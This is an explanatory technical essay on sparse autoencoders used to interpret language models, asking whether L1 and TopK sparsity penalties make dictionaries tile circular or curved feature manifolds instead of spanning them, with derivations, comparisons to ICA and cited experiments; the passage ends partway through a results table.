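# Whether sparsity penalties make flat dictionaries tile feature manifolds instead of spanning them

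## What does it mean for a dictionary to tile a feature manifold or to span it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a direction in a high-dimensional space, with a number for its strength, and only a few parts are active at a time. Together the directions form a dictionary.

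Sparse autoencoders suit features that lie along one direction, but some features need more. In several language models, the days of the week lie around a circle, which needs a plane. A dictionary can span that plane with a few directions that act as coordinate axes, or tile the circle with many directions that each cover a short stretch of it. The sparsity penalty, which keeps most directions inactive, may push autoencoders towards tiling.

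### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it produces one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. Single entries rarely mean much, so interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input, such as "is written in French", that each add their own contribution to the activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the simplest view, every feature has one fixed direction, and the activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.

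A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated it in small networks. Overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it.

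Sparse features can share a dimension with little error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. But a readout that ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer. One feature can take the positive half of the line and the other the negative half, so they interfere only on the rare inputs where both are present.

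A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to run this storage scheme backwards. Write x for an activation. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder first computes a list of values z in one pass:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

x̂ = Dz + b

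Here E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constant offsets. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction. The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. There are usually many more latents than entries in the activation; Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million for GPT-4. Many combinations of decoder directions can therefore reproduce the same activation, and a sparsity rule is needed to select one.

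One such rule is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' absolute values to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The constant λ sets how heavily the sum counts. Decoder directions normally have length one, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the values and stretching the directions. The other common rule, TopK, goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero:

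z = TopK(E(x − b))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. TopK in principle allows negative values, but Gao and colleagues found that the k largest are almost always positive, and their code also applies a ReLU.

Both rules treat each latent separately. Two latents that jointly describe a position in one plane incur the same L1 penalty, or take up the same two places under TopK, as two unrelated latents. A dictionary whose latents are ungrouped in this way is a flat dictionary. Flatness does no harm when features are single directions.

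### Features that need more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered the latents of trained autoencoders and found the standard example of a feature that is not a single direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. With the days numbered α = 0 to 6, day α lies near the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7) in a suitable plane.

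A circle counts as one two-dimensional feature, rather than two ordinary features that share a plane, because it is not reducible. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, with one direction per breed, an example of parts that are never active together. A circle's coordinates are not independent, because the horizontal coordinate determines the vertical one up to a sign however the axes are rotated, and they are active together, because both are nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

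The models also make some use of the circle. Given 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues overwrote the circular part of the activation with the position of a different day and replaced everything else with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answers nearly as much as replacing the whole layer did.

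Engels and colleagues noted that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon, though phrases like "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence that the representation is continuous between days. Explicit clock times shifted the position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. When they steered at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

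If the model has only seven weekday states, a dictionary with seven latents, one per day, is a reasonable description and should not be faulted for breaking up a continuum. Although weekdays are a good example of a feature that needs a plane, they are a doubtful example of a continuous one. Gupta and colleagues left features that vary continuously, such as colour, for later work.

In general, as a feature's value varies, its contribution traces out a curve or surface called the feature manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is its number of free parameters, while its embedding dimension is the dimension of the feature subspace, the smallest flat space that contains the whole manifold. A circle, (cos θ, sin θ), has intrinsic dimension 1, because the angle is its only free parameter, and embedding dimension 2. A helix, (cos θ, sin θ, aθ), also has one free parameter but needs three dimensions.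 A sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 3.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) relates a manifold's embedding and intrinsic dimensions to the two ways a dictionary can represent it. The embedding dimension determines how many directions are needed to span the manifold. The number of local detectors needed to cover it depends on the intrinsic dimension, because a surface needs many more patches than a curve at the same resolution.

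Real activations carry several features at once, so the manifolds have to combine somehow. The model that Bhalla and colleagues use, following several earlier papers, is a sparse sum:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), over the few features i that are active

Here mᵢ is a point on the i-th manifold and fᵢ places that point in activation space. The activation for a sentence about a cold Tuesday would include the sum of a point from a temperature curve and a point from the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition here means that the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the activation. For example, 3,000 circles would need 6,000 dimensions, so they could not fit into a 4,096-dimensional activation without overlap.

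Bhalla and colleagues adopt this model so that the question of whether the autoencoder recovered the manifold has a definite answer. They do not claim that real networks obey it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start from much the same sum and simplify it further by assuming that the feature subspaces are exactly perpendicular, though they concede that real features violate this assumption.

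### Spanning and tiling a circle

A dictionary for the unit circle alone can span it with four latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Spanning means that the same four latents serve the entire circle, and here they reproduce every point exactly. At 30 degrees, the latent for (1, 0) is 0.87, the latent for (0, 1) is 0.5, and the other two are zero. At 210 degrees, the latents for (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have these values instead. A latent cannot be negative, so each of the two axes needs one latent for its positive half and another for its negative half.

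A dictionary could also have 24 latents with directions spaced 15 degrees apart, where only the latent nearest the activation fires. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 does this if its encoder and decoder use the same directions. Every point on the circle is within 7.5 degrees of a direction, and the average squared error is about 0.6 per cent of the squared length of the activation. If the two nearest latents may fire together, the error is zero. The part of the manifold on which a latent is active is called its receptive field. Here the receptive fields are narrow arcs that together cover the circle, so the dictionary tiles it. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and 4, 8 or 24 latents on this circle, and found that more and narrower tiles lowered the total loss slightly.

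So both dictionaries reconstruct the circle well, and low reconstruction error is not evidence for one over the other. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example in a footnote. With infinitely many latents and k = 1, an autoencoder could place a direction at every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly without revealing any structure.

The word "spanning" needs some care here. In the sense of linear algebra the 24 tiles span the plane too, as do any two of them that do not lie on the same line. But nobody could keep two tiles, discard the other 22 and still recover the circle from the values that the encoder produces, because both tiles are silent over most of it. What counts is which latents actually fire and with what values, as well as where the decoder directions point. The definition in Bhalla and colleagues builds this in. An autoencoder captures a manifold M of embedding dimension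 k, to within an error ε, if there is one fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M

where the sum runs over S, zᵢ(x) is the value that the encoder gives to latent i, and Dᵢ is its decoder direction.

Taken literally, the definition allows two latents for a circle, but two non-negative latents can represent the circle only if a constant offset shifts all of it into the positive quadrant. The four-latent arrangement therefore does not strictly meet the definition. It still fits the definition's intent, because the set of latents is small, does not change from point to point, and would not become more accurate with further latents. Using twice as many latents is also a small excess compared with what tiling can involve.

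Tiling comes in degrees. If each of the 24 latents fires only on its own 15-degree arc, the latents rarely fire together, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. If each fires over a 90-degree arc, six are active at every point and much of what they encode is redundant, which is called dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from a real autoencoder. One latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of a temperature manifold, and another, for extreme heat, fires at the opposite end. Both labels are accurate, but someone reading them separately would have no reason to suspect that the two latents belong to one scale.

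Tiling also occurs outside language models. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field found that sparse coding, the method from which sparse autoencoders descend, learns localised, oriented edge detectors when trained on natural images. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) describes such a dictionary as a discrete tiling of a manifold whose coordinates are position, orientation and scale. Place cells in the hippocampus are similar. Each fires when an animal is in one particular region of its surroundings, so together they cover the space.

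### What is at stake

An autoencoder trained on a circle can use either four latents or 24, so something in the training must determine which it uses. The L1 penalty is the obvious candidate. It is less obvious that TopK, which does not penalize the size of a latent's value, has the same effect, or that independent component analysis (ICA), an older way of finding directions in data, would favor tiles at all. A clean circle is also a special case, and the preference for tiles could disappear once the data vary in other ways, so it remains unclear how common tiling is in autoencoders trained on real networks.

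Even if tiling is common, it might do little damage. The tiles of a circle all lie in the circle's plane, so an analyst who could work out which latents belong together might merge them after training and recover the plane. The analyst would have to find the right group among tens of thousands or millions of latents, and the group's values would still have to trace the manifold once the contributions of other features are mixed in. Merging after training also doesn't recover the features that the dictionary missed. An autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, and the 20 extra ones on the circle could have represented rarer features instead.

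## Why does an L1 penalty prefer many local latents where ICA has no preference?

Independent component analysis (ICA), like a sparse autoencoder, describes data as a weighted sum of learned directions. ICA normally finds exactly as many directions as the data have dimensions, whereas a sparse autoencoder has extra latents. Comparing the two methods on a circle shows that an L1 penalty produces tiles only when there are extra latents.

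### ICA on a circle

The standard illustration of ICA is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so the recordings x depend on the voices s through

x = As

where A is an unknown matrix of weights. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, explain how to recover both A and s from the recordings alone, provided that the voices are statistically independent. A sum of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the signals themselves do. The directions along which the data look least Gaussian are therefore likely to be the original voices. A common measure is kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, positive for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails, and negative for a flat one.

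In the basic version of ICA, the matrix A is square, so two recordings give two components. ICA cannot determine the order, scale or sign of the components, but these rarely matter. The usual procedure first stretches the data until they vary equally in every direction, which leaves only a rotation of the axes to find.

Hyvärinen and Oja show that this search fails if the voices are Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian signals of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the directions in A can't be recovered from the data.

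Points spread evenly around a circle are not Gaussian, but their distribution is also unchanged by rotation. After scaling to unit variance, the projection of the circle onto an axis at angle φ is √2 cos(θ − φ). Every θ is equally likely, so this projection has the same distribution for every φ. Its kurtosis is −1.5 at every rotation, and any other score that depends only on the distributions along the two axes is constant too. An ICA program will still return two perpendicular axes, but their angle depends only on sampling noise or the starting point of the search. Kurtosis is also −1.5 at every rotation for seven evenly spaced points, such as an idealised weekday circle.

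The circle also violates ICA's main assumption, since no rotation makes its two coordinates independent. Independent subspace analysis relaxes that assumption. In Cardoso's 1998 version, called multidimensional ICA, components may depend on others in their own group but not on components in other groups. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, describe each group by its norm, the length of the data's projection onto the group's subspace, and search for the subspaces whose norms are as independent as possible.

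The method gives sensible groups on real data. *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer) used it to learn 40 groups of four filters from 160-dimensional data taken from small patches of wildlife photographs. The filters in a group had nearly the same orientation, frequency and position but different phases, so each group's norm responded to a striped pattern regardless of exactly where its light and dark bands fell. With one filter per group, the method is ordinary ICA.

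On the circle, independent subspace analysis can put both coordinates into one group, whose norm is the same at every point. The angle of the axes within the group is still arbitrary, but this doesn't matter when the aim is to find the plane.

### What spare latents change

Suppose that an autoencoder has only two latents for a circle of radius 1, with perpendicular decoder directions, and that the latents may be negative. An exact reconstruction of the point at angle θ then has an L1 cost of

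|cos(θ − φ)| + |sin(θ − φ)|

where φ is again the angle of the axes. A point on an axis costs 1 and a point halfway between two axes costs √2, or about 1.41. The average over the circle is 4/π, about 1.273. Rotating the axes changes which points are cheap, but it does not change the average. With two latents, then, the L1 penalty cannot choose between rotations any more than ICA can.

Sparse coding and ICA agree here because they are close to being the same method when the number of directions equals the number of dimensions. Hoyer notes in *Non-negative sparse coding* that a noisy ICA model with exponentially distributed components gives an L1 objective, with a slightly different rule for fixing the scale.

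Now let the autoencoder have m non-negative latents, with directions evenly spaced at an angle δ = 2π/m. With m = 4, this is the spanning dictionary, and its cost is the same as that of two signed latents. In general, a point lies between two neighbouring directions, at an angle ψ from one and δ − ψ from the other. Those two latents reproduce it exactly with the values

sin(δ − ψ)/sin δ and sin ψ/sin δ

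The sum of these values is cos(ψ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2). It equals 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction and rises to 1/cos(π/m) halfway between two directions. Averaging over ψ gives

mean L1 cost = tan(π/m)/(π/m)

| Latents | Mean L1 cost | Arc on which each latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 180° |
| 8 | 1.055 | 90° |
| 24 | 1.006 | 30° |
| 48 | 1.001 | 15° |

The L1 cost can be pictured as the length of a path. A latent with value 0.7 moves the reconstruction 0.7 units in its direction. With four latents, the reconstruction reaches the point at 45 degrees by going 0.71 units right and 0.71 units up, a path of 1.41 units to a point 1 unit away. Latents in more directions allow a shorter path, but no dictionary can bring the cost below 1, because that is the straight-line distance.

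With m latents, the L1 penalty per point exceeds 1 by roughly (π/m)²/3, so each doubling of m removes about three quarters of this excess. Going from four latents to eight lowers the penalty by 0.218 per point, while going from 24 to infinitely many would lower it by only 0.006. Still, the penalty never stops falling as latents are added. The autoencoders that Michaud and colleagues trained on a circle behaved similarly, and their loss could keep falling until dozens of latents represented the circle.

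For every m, two latents are active at almost every point. As m grows, each latent is active on a smaller part of the circle, but there are proportionally more of them. The L1 penalty falls only because the directions of the two active latents are closer to that of the activation. A rule that only limits the number of active latents to two, such as TopK with k = 2, therefore gives no preference among the rows of the table, so if TopK favours tiles, it must be for another reason.

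Spare latents alone don't break the tie either, because without a penalty all these dictionaries still have zero reconstruction error. Hoyer illustrated this in 2002 with 3 × 3 pixel images built from ten patterns, the six possible single bars (horizontal or vertical) and the four possible double bars. A double bar is two single bars side by side, so the six single bars can reconstruct every image. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which minimises only reconstruction error, found the six single bars when it had six components, but with ten it did not find them all. Hoyer's method, which adds an L1 penalty, found all ten patterns with ten components, because representing a double bar with one component instead of two reduces the penalty.

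In Hoyer's experiment, the extra directions were real patterns used to generate the images. Extra directions on a circle don't correspond to anything in particular, but using them still lowers the L1 penalty.

A penalty on the norm of a group, as in independent subspace analysis, would not favor many local latents. That norm is the straight-line distance from the origin, so two perpendicular directions in one group already have a penalty of 1 at every point of the circle. The incentive to tile comes from summing the absolute values of the coordinates, and it grows with the number of coordinates. On a unit sphere in three dimensions, three perpendicular axes have a mean L1 penalty of 1.5. In ten dimensions, the mean penalty for ten perpendicular axes is about 2.6, while the straight-line distance is still 1.

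### Why a basis always leaves something to gain

These calculations assume that the latents reproduce every point exactly. L1 training doesn't produce exact reconstructions, because slightly reducing a latent's value lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that this shrinkage leaves error that extra latents can reduce, even when the existing latents already span the feature subspace.

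They write the loss for an activation h as

½‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where D is the decoder matrix, as before, and a holds the latents' values, which may be negative. This λ is half the constant that one would put in front of the penalty if the squared error had no factor of ½. The feature lies in a d-dimensional subspace and fills the whole sphere of radius t in it, with every point equally likely. The unit circle is the case t = 1 and d = 2.

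The argument starts from a dictionary of d perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d. Because they are perpendicular, the best value of each latent depends only on its own coordinate of the activation, h_k:

a_k = sign(h_k) · max(|h_k| − λ, 0)

Every active latent thus falls short of its coordinate by exactly λ. As long as λ is smaller than t/√d, there are regions of the sphere in which all the latents are active, and the part that they fail to reconstruct is

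r = λ(±v₁ ± v₂ … ± v_d)

with the same signs as the coordinates of h. This residual is λ√d long, and it points diagonally between the axes.

Suppose we add one more direction w in the same subspace and raise its latent from zero to a small value ε. The error term falls by about ε(w · r) and the penalty rises by ελ, so the new latent pays for itself wherever w · r is greater than λ. If w has coordinates c₁, …, c_d, then for activations whose coordinates have matching signs,

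w · r = λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|) = λ‖c‖₁

The absolute coordinates of a unit vector add up to more than 1 unless the vector lies along one of the axes. Every direction in the subspace other than the basis directions themselves therefore pays for itself in some region of the sphere, which is Theorem 2 of the paper. Elsewhere, the new latent can stay at zero and do no harm. Proposition 2 turns this into a guaranteed fall in the average loss:

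fall ≥ (λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)² · P

Here P is the probability that an activation lies in the region where all the basis latents are active and the signs match. The dictionary spans the same subspace as before, so the gain does not come from better coverage.

On the unit circle with λ = 0.1, a third direction at 45 degrees has ‖c‖₁ = 1.414 and P = 0.218, so the guaranteed fall in average loss is only about 0.0002, from 0.118. The bound is very loose because it comes from a small adjustment that leaves the other latents where they were. If all three latents take their best values, the average loss falls by about 0.009, or 8 per cent.

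Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed size, in which the spare latents begin as duplicates of the basis directions. Such a dictionary is not even a local minimum, because an arbitrarily small rotation of one duplicate lowers the average loss while the original basis stays in place. Training proceeds by small steps, so it can break up a basis with redundant copies into tiles without having to cross a loss barrier.

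The assumptions are restrictive. A circle of fixed radius meets them, but a curve that winds through five dimensions does not fill a four-dimensional sphere, and a real feature may vary in magnitude as well as direction. The result also covers only a single feature in isolation, and it compares dictionaries by the lowest loss that any codes could achieve. A trained encoder must compute its codes in one pass, and it may fall further short of the best codes with some dictionaries than with others. On the circle, a ReLU encoder can produce the ideal codes for four latents exactly, but it can only approximate those for finer tiles. Dalili and Mahdavi say that their result does not establish a preference under TopK. They have a separate argument for that case, which counts how many directions a limited number of active latents would need.

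### How far the splitting goes

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies where the process ends, which comparing a basis with a basis plus one direction does not show. Dorrell uses the same loss up to a factor of two, but with non-negative latents and a learned offset b in the decoder.

Suppose two latents with different directions are active on the same activation, with values z₁ and z₂, and together move the reconstruction from b to some point. A single new latent pointing from b to that point could produce the same reconstruction with a value equal to the distance between them. This distance is less than z₁ + z₂, because a straight line is shorter than a path that follows the two directions in turn, so the replacement lowers the penalty. If the dictionary can have any number of latents, the same replacement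 lowers the penalty for every activation that uses two or more latents, until each activation uses just one.

Activations on the same ray from b can share a latent, since they differ only in their distance from b. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore has one latent for each ray that contains activations more than λ from b. Encoding closer activations would not reduce the loss. For weak penalties, the best b is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations. On a uniform circle, this is the centre.

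The number of rays depends on the shape of the data. Dorrell gave ten latents to data that vary along a single line, and only two became active, one for each end. Even a dense cluster of points far out on one side gets no latent of its own. Sun and colleagues had already found such opposed pairs among the frequently active latents of autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, a language model from Google. In two dimensions, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that form a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. The cross spans the same plane as a circle. So even with a two-dimensional subspace and surplus latents, the dictionary tiles only if the data point in many different directions within the subspace.

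One can also test whether a dictionary has reached this end point by checking the lengths of its residuals. A new latent can lower the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty, and it reduces the error most when it points along the residual of some activation. If that residual has length ‖r‖, the error falls at a rate of ‖r‖ per unit of the latent's value, while the penalty rises at a rate of λ. New latents therefore stop helping only when every residual is at most λ long.

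No finite dictionary passes this test on a uniform circle. Take the point halfway between two neighbouring directions, where both latents are active. At the best codes, the residual must have a component of exactly λ along the direction of each active latent, since otherwise changing that latent's value would lower the loss. By symmetry, the residual points along the line midway between the two directions, at an angle of π/m to each. Its length is therefore

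‖r‖ = λ/cos(π/m)

The residual's length is 1.414λ with four latents, 1.082λ with eight and 1.009λ with 24. It approaches λ but always exceeds it, so another latent could always lower the loss. Uneven spacing doesn't change this, because the same argument applies inside any gap. If λ is so large that neither neighbour is active, the residual is the whole activation, which is still longer than λ unless λ is large enough to keep every latent inactive.

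The L1 penalty formally prefers infinitely many latents, but in practice most of the gain comes from the first few. With λ = 0.1 and the best possible codes, the average loss on the unit circle is 0.118 with four latents, 0.100 with eight and 0.0955 with 24, against a limit of 0.095. Going from four to eight lowers the loss by 15 per cent, whereas adding any number beyond 24 lowers it by at most about half a per cent. An autoencoder of limited size should therefore stop splitting the circle once an extra latent would reduce the loss more on another feature.

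The seven weekdays are an example of a discrete circular feature. Suppose their activations lie exactly at the corners of a heptagon and one latent is aimed at each day. Every active latent then has the value 1 − λ and every residual is exactly λ, so an eighth latent cannot lower the loss. A dictionary of four perpendicular half-axes would have a mean L1 norm of about 1.27 on these points, compared with 1 for the seven latents. The penalty therefore favours tiles here too, and each tile matches one day. Real weekday activations scatter a little around the seven points, so splitting could in principle continue, but a latent that misses an activation by 6 degrees adds a squared error of only about 1 per cent of the activation's squared length.

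Taken to its limit, the ray argument applies to whole activations rather than to separate features. The L1 penalty on the activation for a cold Tuesday is lowest when a single latent represents cold Tuesdays, instead of one latent for the temperature and another for the weekday. With unlimited latents, the penalty would therefore give every combination of features its own latent, breaking up even ordinary one-dimensional features. The penalty pushes in this direction, but a real dictionary has too few latents for every combination, so the arrangement an autoencoder reaches depends on how it divides them among many features.

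Real autoencoders appear to be far from the end point. Dorrell estimated λ at about 2.3 for an autoencoder with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small. Its residuals had a standard deviation of around 3 along the direction in which they varied most, so some residuals must be longer than λ. More latents could still lower the loss, but they might do so either by representing a missing feature or by splitting a manifold.

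### When ICA finds local components too

ICA has no preference on a flat circle because rotating the circle in its plane leaves it unchanged. When a circular variable takes up more than two dimensions, the symmetry is weaker and ICA can produce local components without spare latents, as in a model of the brain's spatial cells.

Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, simulated a rat moving through a virtual room and fed its view, a strip of 320 by 40 colour pixels, into a hierarchical network. The network used slow feature analysis, which finds functions of the input that change as slowly as possible over time while remaining uncorrelated with each other. When the simulated rat ran fast and turned slowly, the slowest functions depended only on the direction φ of its head. The first eight were close to what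 the mathematics predicts:

cos φ, sin φ, cos 2φ, sin 2φ, cos 3φ, sin 3φ, cos 4φ, sin 4φ

None of these is local. All of them vary around the full circle, and all but the first two have several peaks.

The eight functions place head direction on a closed curve in eight dimensions. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 but embedding dimension 8, because it keeps bending into new directions. Franzius and colleagues applied ICA to the eight outputs and obtained eight components, most of which had a single peak, each at a different head direction, much like the head-direction cells recorded in rats. When the rat instead turned quickly relative to its running speed, 16 slow functions of its position gave components that were mostly active in one part of the room, like place cells.

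ICA can distinguish between rotations here because some combinations of the eight waves are much less symmetric than others. Each wave has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of −1.5. Adding the four cosines with equal weights gives a single narrow bump, because their peaks line up at φ = 0 and they mostly cancel elsewhere. This bump has a skewness of 1.6 and a kurtosis of 1.6. The ICA algorithm in the simulation uses only these two statistics, and both are larger in absolute value for the bumps than for the individual waves. Shifting all the bumps around the circle by the same angle doesn't change the score, so the data determine that the components should be local but not where their peaks should be.

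A variation of the place-cell simulation supports this explanation. When Franzius and colleagues restricted the network to linear functions, it found only every second expected slow function, and most of the ICA components then had two or more peaks. ICA had fewer waves to combine, so it had fewer ways to cancel the activity away from the main peak.

In other runs, Franzius and colleagues replaced ICA with competitive learning, in which the number of output units is a free choice. Doubling that number made the cells cover the space more densely but did not change the kind of cell that emerged.

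The eight head-direction components therefore tile the manifold, since most have one narrow receptive field, but they also span the feature subspace. There are only as many of them as the curve has embedding dimensions, and the same eight represent every point on it. An L1 autoencoder with more than eight latents could still lower its loss by splitting the curve further, because every head direction lies on its own ray. When a trained autoencoder's latents are local, one still has to compare their number with the manifold's embedding dimension to tell whether the L1 penalty has produced a surplus, because latents can have narrow receptive fields without one.

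## Does limiting the number of active latents (TopK) have the same effect?

TopK doesn't penalize the size of a latent's value, so the shorter paths that favor finer tiles under an L1 penalty don't lower its loss. TopK also doesn't shrink the latents' values. Once it has selected the active latents, their best values are those of an ordinary least-squares fit. If their directions span the feature subspace, that fit is exact, so adding another direction can't reduce the error.

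TopK limits how many directions can contribute to one reconstruction. If fewer latents are available to a feature than its embedding dimension, no fixed basis can reproduce the feature, so the dictionary tiles it.

### The circle with one or two active latents

With k = 1, the reconstruction of a point on the unit circle has to lie along a single decoder direction. If the point is at an angle ψ from the nearest direction, the latent's best value is cos ψ and the squared error is sin²ψ. For m evenly spaced latents, the mean squared error is

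½ − sin(2π/m)/(4π/m)

The loss is 0.182 with four latents, 0.050 with eight and 0.006 with 24. Going from four to eight cuts it by 73 per cent, whereas the same step cut it by 15 per cent with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1.

With k = 2, all three dictionaries can reproduce the circle exactly, so they tie if the codes are the best possible. With a one-pass encoder, the dictionary with four latents does best. The last column of the table assumes that each latent's encoder weights point along its decoder direction.

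| Latents | Error, k = 1 | Error, k = 2, best codes | Error, k = 2, one-pass encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.005 |

With 24 latents, the encoder gives the two latents nearest a point almost equal values wherever the point lies between them. The reconstruction therefore stays close to the line midway between their directions, and the second latent adds almost nothing. So TopK favors tiling much more strongly than L1 does when k = 1, but on an isolated circle it no longer favors it when k = 2.

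### How many directions a small budget requires

Dalili and Mahdavi extend this reasoning to more dimensions with what they call a k-sparse covering number. Take a feature whose points lie at distance t from the origin, in a subspace of dimension d. The covering number is the smallest N for which some set of N directions brings every point of the feature within ε of the span of at most k of them. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound for budgets below the dimension:

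N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k) when k < d

Here C is a positive constant that depends on d, k and how much of the sphere the feature fills. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions reconstructs the feature exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat space of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of it form a band whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). A dictionary of N directions has at most kN^k sets of k or fewer directions, and their bands together must cover the feature. Therefore N^k · (ε/t)^(d−k) is at least some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

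For a circle with k = 1, the exponent is 1, so halving the largest error takes about twice as many directions. This matches the exact calculation, in which the largest error is sin(π/m). In four dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 8 with one active latent, by 2 with two and by only 1.26 with three. The closer the budget is to the dimension, the less the bound grows when the error is halved.

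The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle and an ordinary sphere do, but a helix does not, because it is a curve in a three-dimensional subspace, where the sphere is a surface. With k = 1, the number of directions needed for a smooth curve of finite length grows no faster than 1/ε, regardless of its embedding dimension. The theorem can therefore greatly overstate the number of directions needed for a feature that has few free parameters but bends through many dimensions.

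The theorem also concerns only what a dictionary needs, and training may produce more. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK autoencoders with 256 latents and k = 4 on a circle, a sphere and a helix, each placed in 64 dimensions with 5 per cent noise. Four is more than the embedding dimension of each shape, yet the latents still had localised activation profiles on the circle and the helix. TopK selects k latents whether or not the feature needs that many, and the loss does not discourage an autoencoder with hundreds of spare latents from using local, partly redundant ones.

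### One budget for many features

Dalili and Mahdavi extend their bound to activations that contain several features and some noise, but only when k, the total number of active latents, is smaller than the dimension of the feature being considered. Language-model autoencoders often have a k of 64 or more, far above the dimension of a circle, so the extension doesn't apply to a circle in such an autoencoder. TopK can still favour tiles there, because all the features in an activation share the same k active latents.

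Suppose that every activation is the sum of a point on a unit circle and a one-dimensional feature of size 1, in a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane, and that k = 2. If four perpendicular half-axes represent the circle, reconstructing a typical point exactly takes both active latents and leaves out the other feature, giving an error of 1. Using one latent for the circle and one for the feature lowers the average error to 0.182. With 24 tiles on the circle instead of half-axes, using one latent for each gives an average error of 0.006. Tiling therefore has lower error even though k equals the circle's embedding dimension. If k were 3, the half-axes would reconstruct the activation exactly and tiling would have no advantage.

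Whether TopK favors tiling therefore depends on how k compares with the summed embedding dimensions of all the features present. Representing the circle with one of 24 tiles instead of two half-axes frees one of the k places and adds 0.006 to the error, so tiling reduces the total error whenever another latent could use that place to remove more than 0.006. An autoencoder trained on a language model never reconstructs the model's activations perfectly, so a freed place nearly always has some use. TopK can thus favor tiling even when k is much larger than the dimension of any single feature, as long as the dictionary has enough spare latents for the tiles.

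BatchTopK, a variant that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study in *Sparse but Wrong*, keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of inputs, with an average of k per input. If one input uses fewer latents, another can use more.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of a shared budget of active latents on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions. Each activation combined four of 256 features, and each feature had a subspace of between 1 and 16 dimensions. The TopK autoencoders had 4,096 latents. For each feature, they counted the latents that made up 90 per cent of the dictionary's contribution within that feature's subspace.

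| Feature dimension | Latents, k = 64 | Latents, k = 32 | Variance explained, k = 64 | Variance explained, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
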